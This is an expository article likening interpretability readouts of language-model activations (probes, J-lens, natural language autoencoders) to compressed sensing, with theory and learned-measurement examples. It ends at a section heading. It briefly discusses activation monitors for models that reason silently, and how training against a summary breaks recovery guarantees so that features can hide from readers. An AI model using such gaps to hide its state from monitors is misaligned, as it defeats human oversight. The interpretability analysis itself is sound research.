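# What a Short Summary Reveals of an AI Model's Internal State: Learned Measurements in Compressed Sensing as a Model

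## What it means to recover an internal state from a summary

A large language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token and layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called an activation, that carries what it has computed so far. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examines seven open models whose activations contain from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers each. A text of a thousand tokens produces a thousand activations at every layer. Nobody can read them directly, so anyone who wants to know what a model is doing inside works from a much shorter summary.

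Here, a "summary" is any shorter representation of the internal state. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that learns to read one named property from activations. It outputs a single score, such as the probability that the text is French. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the method of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a few words by ranking the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say them, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, the ranking includes "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), produces whole paragraphs. One language model turns the activation into text,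 and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

The reader of a summary may be a researcher, another model, as in the NLA, or the model itself, which can report only a small part of its own state. Such readings matter more as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and gives this as one reason to build monitors that inspect activations directly.

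Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of a similar problem, recovering a long signal, such as an image, from a small number of measurements. Because there are fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many signals generally fit the measurements. Recovery is still possible when the signal is sparse, meaning that few of its entries are nonzero, and the measurements meet certain conditions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explicitly links this theory to neural networks, describing a network that stores many rarely active properties in few dimensions as doing something close to compressed sensing.

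### Two compressions in series

The comparison needs a hypothesis about what an activation contains. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation, such as "the text is French", whose value the activation carries. Under the linear model each feature has a direction of its own, which is a list of d numbers, as long as the activation. The activation is a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights are the feature values. If D is the matrix whose n columns are the directions, and z is the list of the n feature values, then

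h = Dz,

where h is the activation. The matrix D is the dictionary. The list z is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Sparsity is a natural guess for language, since most passages are not in French and do not mention a dog.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration of activations adding. They showed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of an elephant with a pink ball. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activation for the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and both together gave the same result, while the raw pixels showed no significant additive effect. This is evidence for additivity in a few examples, but it doesn't establish the right list of features. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature, lean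 towards one of them and warn against settling on a definition too early.

If there are more features than dimensions (n larger than d), D compresses a long list into a shorter one. The model itself performs this compression, and the resulting overlap of features is called superposition. Some researchers dispute that superposition explains what they see in networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that it was the wrong explanation for the apparently tangled neurons of InceptionV1, an early image network, and blames architectural flaws and weak tools instead.

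A second compression takes place between the activation and its reader. A reading is one number that comes from measuring a signal. A linear reading multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With r such readings, the summary is y = Φh, where Φ is a matrix with r rows. The whole chain is then

z → h = Dz → y = Φh = ΦDz = Az, with A = ΦD.

What the reader can learn about the features depends on the product A. A well-chosen Φ can still give a poor A if the feature directions overlap too much, and a good dictionary does not help if Φ misses half of it.

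Signal processing researchers have studied this chain. Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst (2008), in *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries*, combined a random measurement matrix with a fixed dictionary and showed that the product can still permit recovery of the sparse list of coefficients. Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010), in *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*, sought to recover only the signal that the coefficients add up to. If two columns of the dictionary are identical, the measurements are the same whichever of the two coefficients is nonzero, so the list cannot be recovered. The signal is also the same in both cases, and it may well be recoverable.

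For language models, "recovering the state" can therefore mean recovering the activation h or recovering an entry of z. An NLA's training rewards text from which the other model can rebuild h, while a probe estimates one entry of z. A paragraph could allow a nearly perfect reconstruction of h without showing which of two almost parallel features produced it.

The designer of a radar receiver chooses the measurements and usually has a suitable dictionary from the physics of the signal. Someone reading a language model's internal state can choose only the measurements, Φ, because training has fixed the dictionary, D, and did so without regard to outside readers.

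The null space of a measurement matrix A is the set of changes to a signal that leave every reading unchanged. A probe that computes one linear score from an activation of 5,376 numbers has a null space of 5,375 dimensions, so the activation can change in that many independent directions without affecting the score. If any activation were possible, the reader would learn almost nothing about it from the score. But many of these changes would turn a sparse list of features into one that is not sparse, and a reader who knows that the state is sparse can rule them out. Whether this rules out enough changes to recover the state depends on A.

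### Three features and two readings

A small example with three features and two readings shows what can go wrong. Feature 1 is "the text is French", feature 2 is "the text is a question" and feature 3 is "the text is about cooking". The columns of A are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so the readings are z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃.

Suppose first that exactly one feature is active. The two readings then identify which of the three features it is, whatever its value. If the second reading is zero, the text is French. If the first is zero, the text is a question. If the two are equal and nonzero, it is about cooking.

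A question in French that has nothing to do with cooking has z = (1,1,0) and gives the readings (1,1). An English recipe, with z = (0,0,1), gives the same readings. A sends the difference between the two lists, (1,1,−1), to zero, so the difference lies in the null space. Every list of the form (1−t, 1−t, t) therefore produces the same readings. A decoder that looks for the sparsest explanation will choose cooking, which is correct for the recipe but wrong for the French question, and the error can't be detected from the readings.

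Next, replace the third column by (0,0). The table lists the readings for every combination of features at value 1.

| Active features | Readings if column 3 is (1,1) | Readings if column 3 is (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| French | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| question | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| cooking | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| French, question | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| French, cooking | (2,1) | (1,0) |
| question, cooking | (1,2) | (0,1) |
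| all three | (2,2) | (1,1) |

With (1,1) in the third column, the summary mixes features, so every feature affects the readings, but some combinations give the same readings. The table understates this ambiguity because it allows only the values 0 and 1. If features can take other values, the readings (2,1) fit both a French text about cooking and a question in French whose French feature has the value 2.

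With weights of (0,0) for the cooking feature, the summary selects the other two features. The reader recovers those two exactly, in every combination, without assuming sparsity, but the cooking feature has no effect on the readings, whatever its value. Knowing that at most one feature is active no longer helps, because a recipe gives the same readings as a text with no active feature, and no decoder, however powerful, can tell them apart.

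Which design is better depends on what the reader wants to learn. A summary that selects suits someone who only wants to know whether the text is French, and a probe does roughly that. Someone who does not know in advance what to look for needs a summary that mixes. Elhage and colleagues saw both patterns inside small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important ones, in separate directions, but when they were sparse, it stored more of them along overlapping directions.

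The matrix A alone does not show where the loss occurred. The activation may have three dimensions and keep the features separate, while the reader's two measurements do not distinguish them. A better Φ would fix this. Or the activation may have only two dimensions, and D may already have the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). In that case, even a reader with the complete activation could not tell a French question from a recipe, because both produce the same activation.

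How much a reader can recover from a given set of readings also depends on the decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features are combined into a single number, h = z₁ − z₂. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. A simple nonlinear decoder interprets a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.01, it explains about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features become. A weak result from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the activation lacks the feature. The nonlinear decoder's 99% is an average over likely inputs, and the decoder is still wrong every time both features are active.

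### The argument to test

Put together, the comparison suggests an argument with four premises:

1. The state is sparse in some dictionary.
2. The reader knows that dictionary.
3. The summary keeps a trace of every feature and has enough readings for the number of features that are active.
4. The decoder can carry out the recovery, and it reports what the readings fix, not what its prior supplies. (A prior is what a decoder assumes about likely signals before it sees the readings.)

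Therefore the reader recovers the state.

Klindt and colleagues make the closest published argument. They derive that a network's activations are a linear function of the underlying features, assuming, among other things, that no feature information is lost and that training reached its optimum. They then use compressed sensing to establish when sparse coding can separate the features. Because nobody knows the true features, they also need measures of interpretability to judge the result. Similarly, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats decoding a sparse list of concepts from an activation as a compressed-sensing problem. In both cases the reader has the entire activation. A person with only a score or a paragraph has less information, and the third premise has to account for that extra loss.

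The toy example shows how each premise can fail. A French question activates two features, but the readings can handle only one, so recovery fails. Recovery can also fail when the reader doesn't know the full dictionary. If the cooking feature produces the readings (1,1), a reader who doesn't know about that feature will report a French question, which fits the readings perfectly. Researchers are in a similar position because, as Shi and colleagues point out, they usually do not know a trained network's features and have to estimate them. Shi and colleagues also distinguish being able to read a feature's value from having evidence that the network uses the feature. Even a complete recovery of z would show only what the state contains, not what the model does with it.

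The third premise has two requirements, and taking more readings satisfies only one of them. A summary could have thousands of readings and still have a column of zeros for some feature, which means that none of the readings depend on that feature.

NLAs provide an example of the decoder's prior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for a text about a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king whom the text never mentions. The dynasty is a reasonable reading of the activation, but the king probably comes from the describing model's expectations about such texts. The two look equally well founded in the explanation.

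Compressed sensing is only an analogy here, because real activations fit h = Dz only approximately and many summaries are not linear readings. Classical compressed sensing fixes its measurements before the signal arrives. The J-lens also starts with a fixed matrix, but it then rescales the result, turns it into scores and shows only the highest, so which scores the reader sees depends on the activation. An NLA differs even more, because it samples its text at random and can describe the same activation differently on different runs. Such summaries have no null space in the strict sense, but the reader still cannot tell apart activations that lead to the same words or the same distribution of possible paragraphs. Algebra can identify these activations for a matrix, but for a paragraph someone has to change the activation and see whether the text changes too.

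## When a few measurements determine a sparse signal

The third premise requires enough readings for the number of active features, and compressed sensing makes this requirement exact. As before, z is a k-sparse list of n numbers, and the matrix A turns it into r readings. The reader knows A but not the positions of the nonzero entries. We first assume that the readings y = Az contain no error.

### Uniqueness

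If two different k-sparse signals z and z′ give the same readings, then Az = Az′, so the difference z − z′ lies in the null space of A. The difference can be nonzero only where z or z′ is nonzero, so it has at most 2k nonzero entries.

The converse also holds. If the null space contains a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, we can split these entries into two groups of at most k and reverse the signs in one group. This gives two different k-sparse signals with the same readings. The readings therefore determine every k-sparse signal if and only if the null space contains no nonzero 2k-sparse vector. In the three-feature example, the vector (1,1,−1) in the null space has three nonzero entries, so the readings determine every signal with one active feature but not every signal with two.

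Equivalently, any 2k columns of A must be linearly independent, which requires at least 2k rows. *Compressed sensing and best k-term approximation* (Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore, 2006) shows that 2k rows can be enough, however long the signal is. One such matrix is built from n different positive numbers x₁, …, xₙ, with column j containing the powers 1, xⱼ, xⱼ², …, xⱼ²ᵏ⁻¹. Any 2k of these columns are linearly independent.

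For k = 1 the two readings are zⱼ and zⱼxⱼ, and their ratio shows which entry is active. But if a thousand values of xⱼ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, neighbouring columns differ by only about 0.001. When the active entry has the value 1, an error of that size in the second reading makes the ratio match the wrong entry. The same problem affects larger k, so recovery with these matrices is numerically unstable when n is large.

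Decoding the readings is a separate problem. The obvious method, searching for the sparsest signal that fits them, has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of positions to try when n = 1,000 and k = 10. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

### Recovery by l1 minimization

The usual alternative is l1 minimization, also known as basis pursuit. Among all signals that fit the readings, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values,

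‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|.

This problem can be solved efficiently. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write each entry as the difference of two nonnegative numbers, which turns the task into a linear program. They also explain geometrically why the answer tends to be sparse. The signals with ‖z‖₁ ≤ 1 form a body whose corners lie on the coordinate axes. As this body expands, its first contact with the set of signals that fit the readings tends to be at a corner or an edge, where many entries are zero.

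This method can fail even when the sparsest signal is unique. One example is a matrix with the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (3,1). Any two of them are linearly independent, so the readings determine every signal with one nonzero entry. The signal (1,0,0) gives the readings (1,0), but so does (0, −1/3, 1/3), whose absolute values add up to 2/3 rather than 1. The decoder therefore picks the second signal, which is wrong and less sparse.

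The null space property excludes such cases. A matrix has this property of order k if, for every nonzero vector v in its null space and every set S of k positions,

‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_rest‖₁,

where v_S contains the entries of v in S and v_rest contains all the others. In other words, no vector in the null space has half or more of its total absolute value on k positions. The matrix above fails for k = 1, because its null space contains (3,1,−1), which has three fifths of its total on one position.

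To see that the property is sufficient, let the nonzero entries of z lie in S, and let z + v be any other signal that fits the readings, so that v lies in the null space. On S, adding v lowers the sum of absolute values by at most ‖v_S‖₁. Outside S, where z is zero, it raises the sum by exactly ‖v_rest‖₁. By the property, the increase is larger than any decrease, so z has the smallest sum.

The property is also necessary. If some v violates it, the signals −v_S and v_rest have the same readings, and the sum for v_rest is no larger than the sum for the k-sparse signal −v_S, so l1 minimization does not single out −v_S. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) states that l1 minimization recovers every k-sparse signal if and only if the matrix has the null space property of order k. When the matrix has this property, l1 minimization also finds the sparsest signal that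 fits the readings, without searching through all sets of positions.

So far the readings were exact. To deal with errors, the readings of different sparse signals have to be well separated, and the restricted isometry property (RIP) measures this separation. A matrix has the RIP of order s with constant δ, between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Az‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖₂²

for every s-sparse z. Here ‖z‖₂ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The smallest δ that works is written δₛ. Candès and Tao introduced these constants in *Decoding by Linear Programming*.

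At order 2k, the formula applies to the difference between any two k-sparse signals. If two such signals are 1 apart and δ₂ₖ is 0.5, their readings are between 0.71 and 1.22 apart. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two k-sparse signals give the same readings. *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (2013) proves that l1 minimization recovers every k-sparse signal exactly if δ₂ₖ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71, and shows that this threshold is sharp.

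The RIP is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Multiplying every entry of A by 10 breaks the inequality but leaves the null space unchanged, so the readings contain the same information as before.

### How many readings are enough

No simple recipe is known for building matrices with few rows and a good RIP constant, but random matrices usually have a good constant. If the entries of A are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/r, and r is at least a certain constant times k log(n/k), then A has the RIP of order 2k with high probability. For any set of 2k columns, the probability that they are far from perpendicular or have lengths far from 1 falls exponentially as r grows. This bound is strong enough to cover all the sets at once when r exceeds a constant multiple of the logarithm of their number, and that logarithm is at most a constant multiple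 of k log(n/k).

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) works out an example with a million possible features, of which 100 are active. With a constant of 1, the formula gives about 920 readings. The paper mentions 2 as a typical constant, which would double that number. With the constant at 1, a billion possible features would require about 1,610 readings, while 200 active features out of a million would require about 1,700. Doubling the number of active features therefore adds more readings than multiplying the number of possible features by a thousand. These figures assume a nonlinear decoder such as l1 minimization. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that linear decoders need more readings.

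A better matrix or a better decoder cannot improve on this order if recovery has to be stable. In *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011), Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues define stable recovery by the condition

‖z − ẑ‖₁ ≤ C · ‖z − z_k‖₁,

where ẑ is the decoder's answer and z_k keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The error may be at most C times the error of the best k-sparse approximation. For a fixed matrix, they prove the lower bound by comparing volumes:

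1. Choose a large collection of signals, each with k ones and otherwise zeros, so that any two differ in at least k positions. The logarithm of the size of this collection can be of order k log(n/k).
2. Surround each signal with a ball of small perturbations, whose absolute values add up to at most k/(3 + 2C).
3. If perturbed versions of two signals gave the same readings, the decoder would return the same answer for both. Stability would force this answer to be close to both signals, which would then be less than k apart. That contradicts step 1, so the balls cannot overlap in the space of readings.
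4. All the balls fit into a larger one, 4 + 2C times as wide. In a space of r dimensions, it has room for at most (4 + 2C)ʳ of them. The number of readings r must therefore be at least the logarithm of the size of the collection, divided by log(4 + 2C).

A different argument, by Do Ba and colleagues, extends the bound to random matrices that only have to work for each signal with probability 3/4. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) add that the bound applies even to decoders with unlimited computing power.

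This does not contradict the construction with 2k readings, because that construction isn't stable. The bound also applies only to linear readings fixed in advance. A person with access to the whole signal could write down the k largest entries and their positions, which takes 2k numbers. Choosing each linear reading based on the results of earlier ones can also reduce the number needed, as *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (Price and Woodruff, 2012) discusses.

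The bound also assumes the worst possible perturbations. For the same collection of signals, Do Ba and colleagues show that a number of readings proportional to k is enough if the perturbation is random. The decoder compares the readings with those of every signal in the collection and picks the signal whose readings are closest. It needs fewer readings because it has a list of the possible signals and the perturbation is not chosen to cause errors.

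### Noise and small entries

Real readings contain errors, and real signals usually have many small entries in place of exact zeros. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, consider readings y = Az + e, where the error e has a Euclidean length of at most ε. Their decoder looks for the smallest sum of absolute values among all signals whose readings are within ε of y. If the RIP constants satisfy δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, then

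‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ C₁ · ε + C₂ · ‖z − z_k‖₁ / √k.

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the reconstruction and the true signal. The first term on the right accounts for errors in the readings, which recovery multiplies by at most a constant. The second term accounts for imperfect sparsity by adding up the absolute values of all entries outside the k largest and dividing by √k. If ε and these smaller entries are all zero, recovery is exact. For δ₄ₖ = 1/5, the constants are about 12.04 and 8.77.

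Candes and colleagues argue that no method can do fundamentally better on the first term. Even if the positions of the nonzero entries were known in advance, an ordinary least-squares fit to those entries would have an error of about ε.

The second term can be large when many features are small but nonzero. Suppose that the readings are exact, and that out of a million features, 100 have the value 1, another 1,000 have the value 0.001, and the rest are 0. The small values add up to 1, so the error is at most 8.77 × 1/√100, or about 0.88, while the signal has a length of about 10. If all the remaining features had the value 0.001 instead, they would add up to almost 1,000, and the bound would rise to about 877. That bound is useless, since a decoder that always returned all zeros would have an error of only about 10. The small entries would have a Euclidean length of only about 1, but the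 bound depends on their sum, which is large because there are so many of them.

Even a small bound on the total error over all entries does not guarantee that the decoder finds the right set of active features. An error of 0.88 could fall entirely on one entry, so the reconstruction might miss a feature with the value 0.5 or give that value to an inactive feature.

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) gives a more extreme example. In a signal with n entries, one entry is √n and the others are all 1 or −1. With a million entries, the large one is a thousand times the size of any other. For k = 1, an error bound based on the sum of absolute values still permits a reconstruction that is zero everywhere, because the absolute values of the small entries add up to far more than the large entry.

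A stronger guarantee would measure the small entries by their Euclidean length too:

‖z − ẑ‖₂ ≤ C · ‖z − z_k‖₂ for every signal z.

Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore call guarantees of this form "instance optimality". Such a guarantee compares the error for each signal with the error of the best k-sparse approximation of that signal. If both errors are measured as sums of absolute values, on the order of k log(n/k) readings are enough. If both are measured by Euclidean length, Cohen and colleagues prove that at least n/C² readings are needed, even for k = 1. With a million features and C = 2, that is at least 250,000.

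The reason is again the null space. Suppose it contains a vector v with one large entry and many tiny ones. The readings of v are all zero, as are those of the zero signal. The guarantee requires the decoder to return exactly zero for the zero signal, so it also returns zero for v and misses the large entry. But v is almost 1-sparse, so the guarantee allows only a small error. For the guarantee to hold, the null space must not contain any such vector.

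The matrix P that projects signals onto the null space gives a lower bound on r, the number of readings the guarantee requires. Each diagonal entry of P measures how closely a vector in the null space can concentrate on one position, and the guarantee limits each entry to at most 1 − 1/C². The entries sum to the dimension of the null space, which is at least n − r. So n − r ≤ n(1 − 1/C²), which gives r ≥ n/C².

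### Checking a given matrix

A random matrix has the RIP with high probability, but it is hard to confirm that a particular matrix has it. The property concerns every set of s columns, and the number of these sets grows very quickly. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, prove that no efficient method can check the property for all matrices unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient solution.

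The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a matrix of whole numbers has s linearly dependent columns. If it does, some nonzero s-sparse signal gives only zero readings, and the RIP fails for every δ below 1. If it doesn't, the table of inner products between any s columns has a positive whole number as its determinant, so the determinant is at least 1. This keeps the size of the readings above a tiny but known minimum for every s-sparse signal of unit length. After a suitable rescaling, a test for the RIP with δ very close to 1 would distinguish the two cases and so solve the original problem. The result concerns the worst case, and some matrices are still easy to check.

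Showing that a matrix has a poor RIP constant can be much easier, since one bad set of columns is enough. If two columns of length 1 have an inner product of 0.99, then δ₂ is at least 0.99. Telling the two corresponding features apart requires very accurate readings.

Mutual coherence, written μ, is a quantity that anyone can compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, after rescaling all columns to length 1. Rekha, Singh and Neogy (2026), in *Learning the Mathematical Property for Designing Low Mutual Coherence Binary Sensing Matrices*, cite a result of Donoho and Elad that l1 minimization recovers every k-sparse signal if

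k < ½(1/μ + 1).

This test takes little computation, but its limit is conservative. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and many more columns, μ is at least about 1/64, so the formula cannot guarantee recovery of more than 32 active features. For a random matrix with 4,096 rows and a million columns, the earlier count with a constant of 2 would allow almost 250.

Random matrices also provide guarantees for some neural networks. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (Charles, Yin and Rozell, 2016) treats the current state of a recurrent network as a set of measurements of its past inputs. Because the network's connections are random and untrained, the paper can prove that the state can preserve sparse input sequences longer than the number of nodes. Such a proof doesn't carry over to a language model, because its dictionary D comes from training.

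### Guarantees for all signals and for a fixed signal

A guarantee is uniform if, with high probability, a single draw of the matrix A gives an error bound that holds for every signal. The bound of Candes, Romberg and Tao is uniform because it applies to every signal once A satisfies the RIP condition.

A fixed-signal guarantee is weaker than a uniform one but needs fewer readings. For any signal chosen before A is drawn, the bound holds with high probability, but the same matrix may fail for other signals. Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore show that order k log(n/k) random readings achieve the Euclidean guarantee for a fixed signal, whereas the uniform version needs a number proportional to n.

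Some signals still cause trouble, because with so few readings the null space always contains vectors with one large entry and many small ones. But A determines which vectors these are, and a signal chosen before A is unlikely to be among them. Cohen and colleagues also extend the result to signals drawn at random from a fixed distribution, where a single matrix can work for nearly all of them. This is closer to ordinary use, where the same measurements are applied to many typical signals.

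All this assumes that the signals do not depend on the matrix. Hardt and Woodruff describe how easily this assumption can fail. A grocery store might use a short linear summary of its transactions to estimate which items sell best, then change its stock accordingly. The new stock affects future sales, so later signals depend on earlier outputs of the summary, even though nobody is trying to make the estimates wrong.

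To show how much damage such feedback can do, Hardt and Woodruff study a simple task, in which a decoder sees only the readings and has to say whether a signal is short or long. An attacker chooses signals and sees the decoder's answers, but never sees the matrix. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker submits many random signals and keeps those that the decoder calls long.
2. The decoder can react only to the part of a signal that affects the readings. The signals it calls long therefore tend to have a slightly larger part of this kind than average.
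3. By combining many of these signals, the attacker finds a direction that lies almost entirely in the part of the space that the readings can detect.
4. The attacker removes this direction from all later signals and starts again.

After at most r rounds, the remaining signals have almost no effect on the readings, so the decoder can no longer tell long signals from short ones. The total number of signals grows only polynomially with r and with the ratio between "long" and "short". The attack works against every linear summary unless r is nearly as large as n, even if the decoder has unlimited computing power.

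Hardt and Woodruff derive a similar result for sparse recovery. If r is much smaller than n/C², an attacker who sees only the reconstructions can find a signal for which the Euclidean guarantee fails, even when k = 1. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) still presents their theorem on estimating length as a basic limit on linear summaries.

Specific methods can fail sooner. CountSketch is a common random summary for finding the largest entries of a signal. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) describe an attack on its standard decoder that needs a number of queries roughly equal to the size of the summary. They also give a modified version that withstands a number of queries that grows with the square of that size.

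When a language model's training loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends on a summary of its activations, the activations are no longer independent of the measurement matrix. A guarantee for signals fixed in advance then doesn't cover them. Uniform guarantees still hold, because they cover every signal an attacker could choose. But with order k log(n/k) measurements, they provide only the weaker error bound, in which many small entries can hide a large one.

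## Measurement matrices learned from data

The guarantees for random matrices cover every k-sparse signal, including combinations of features that never occur. Real signals have more structure. In a text, "football" is much more likely to appear with "game" than with "biology", and in demographic data a person's income is related to education. Wu, Dimakis and colleagues (2019) give these examples in *Learning a Compressed Sensing Measurement Matrix via Gradient Unrolling* as a reason to train the measurement matrix on samples of the signals it will measure. The matrix then only has to give different readings for signals that actually occur.

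A toy experiment in the same paper shows the effect. Each signal had 100 entries, with five nonzero entries that were always among the first 20. After training with ten readings, the matrix's large weights were concentrated in the first 20 columns. The formula k log(n/k), with a constant of 1, gives about 15 readings for five nonzero entries among 100, but only about 7 for five among 20.

Learning the matrix does not help when the signals have no structure beyond sparsity. For signals with 1,000 entries and ten nonzero ones at random positions, the learned matrix was about as good as a random one. With 50 readings and signals scaled to length 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.190 for the learned matrix and 0.196 for the random one.

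### Why the decoder matters

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way of fitting measurements to data. It finds the r directions along which the samples vary most and uses them as the rows of the matrix. If the decoder is also linear, no other choice of r linear measurements gives a lower mean squared error.

A linear decoder severely limits the recovery of sparse signals. The unstructured signals above vary about equally in all directions, so 70 principal components out of 1,000 explain only about 7% of the variance. But l1 minimization recovered the signals from 70 random readings with an error of 0.0003. Variance is therefore a poor basis for choosing readings for a nonlinear decoder, and it makes sense to train the matrix together with its decoder.

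Training for another purpose can also produce useful measurement matrices. Wu and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Arora and others about word embeddings, which represent each word as a learned list of numbers. When these lists were used as the columns of a measurement matrix, l1 minimization recovered the words of a text almost perfectly, with fewer readings than it needed with a random matrix.

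### Training a matrix through l1 minimization

Wu and colleagues look for the matrix A that minimizes the average squared error when l1 minimization decodes the readings. Gradient descent requires computing how this error changes when a weight in A changes slightly, which is hard because the decoder's output is itself the solution of an optimization problem. They therefore replace the exact decoder with a fixed number T of steps of a simple iterative method and compute the gradient through those steps, a technique called gradient unrolling.

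The result is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it:

1. The encoder computes the readings y = Az.
2. The decoder starts from the estimate ẑ(1) = Aᵀy, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged.
3. Each of the T steps moves all positive entries down and all negative entries up by the same amount, which lowers the sum of absolute values, but it keeps only the part of this move that leaves the readings unchanged:

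   ẑ(t+1) = ẑ(t) − (β/t) · (I − AᵀA) · sign(ẑ(t)).

4. The last layer sets negative entries to zero, because the signals in these experiments are never negative.
5. Training compares the result with z and adjusts the weights in A and the single number β, which controls the step size.

If the rows of A have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, I − AᵀA is the projection onto the null space of A. Each step then changes the estimate only in ways that do not affect the readings. This condition is not restrictive in principle, because any matrix with linearly independent rows can be replaced by one that meets it and has the same null space, and l1 minimization gives the same answer for both. Wu and colleagues do not enforce the condition, but the trained matrices come close to meeting it. They also rescale the values inside each step (batch normalization) because this improved accuracy.

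A signal with two entries and a single reading shows how a step works. If the reading weights the entries by 1/√5 and 2/√5, the signal (0,1) gives the reading 2/√5. The decoder starts from (0.4, 0.8), whose entries add up to 1.2. Both entries are positive, so a step to reduce their sum would lower each by the step size. The decoder applies only the part of this move that leaves the reading unchanged, which lowers the first entry by 0.4 times the step size and raises the second by 0.2 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the estimate becomes the correct signal, (0,1).

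The same matrix fails for the signal (1, 0). This signal's reading is 1/√5, which also fits (0, 0.5), and (0, 0.5) has the smaller sum. If the first entry is almost never active in the training data, this failure hardly affects the training loss.

After training, Wu and colleagues discarded the unrolled decoder and used the learned matrix with an exact solver for l1 minimization restricted to nonnegative signals. They tested this on three synthetic datasets and three real ones: categorical records from Amazon about employees' access to resources, the labels of Wikipedia pages (about 19 active labels out of 30,938), and a collection of news texts. They compared ten methods, including random matrices, PCA, ordinary autoencoders, and a method that selects the best readings from a fixed set.

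The learned matrix with the exact solver did best on all six datasets. Random Gaussian matrices needed 1.1 to 3 times as many readings for perfect recovery. On the Amazon data, the learned matrix needed about half as many readings as a random matrix whose decoder was given the encoding of the categories. That encoding describes the data only coarsely, while training can also pick up which categories tend to occur together.

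Most of the benefit came from the matrix. With 120 readings on the Amazon data, the unrolled decoder had an error of 0.565, while the exact solver had an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ from the same readings. The unrolled decoder was accurate enough to train a good matrix, even though it recovered the data poorly.

Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Based Sparse Measurement Matrix for Image Compressed Sensing*, found that a learned matrix can also transfer between quite different decoders. They trained it together with a convolutional network and then used it with three classical reconstruction methods. It improved image quality by 0.9 to 4.2 decibels (dB) over a random Gaussian matrix, and a 3 dB gain means roughly half the mean squared error. A matrix with 80% of its weights set to zero did about as well as the full one.

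### Reporting a radio channel with 20 numbers

A mobile base station with many antennas needs a description of the channel, meaning how the signal from each antenna reaches a given phone. The phone has to send this description back, which uses transmission capacity. With 256 antennas, the channel consists of 256 complex numbers, or 512 real ones. When the phone expresses the channel in terms of directions, only a few entries are large, because the signal arrives along only a few paths.

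*Compressed CSI Feedback With Learned Measurement Matrix for mmWave Massive MIMO*, by Wu, Liu and Cheng (2019), applies the unrolled autoencoder to this problem. They simulated 20,000 channels with three paths each, trained the matrix on 80% of them and kept 10% for the final test. The base station trains the matrix and shares it with the phones, so each phone only has to multiply its channel by that matrix. The table gives the percentage of test channels that l1 minimization recovered exactly.

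| Readings | Learned matrix | Best of five random types | Random Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 98.7 | 30.2 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 99.6 | 89.2 | 58.5 |
| 35 | 100 | 99.8 | 84.8 |
| 40 | 100 | 99.8 | 97.7 |

The difference is very large at 20 readings and almost gone at 35, at least for the best type of random matrix, so learning helps most when readings are scarce. But the training and test channels came from the same simulation and all had three paths, so the 95.9% does not measure how well the matrix would handle a channel with six.

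### Learning which frequencies an MRI scanner records

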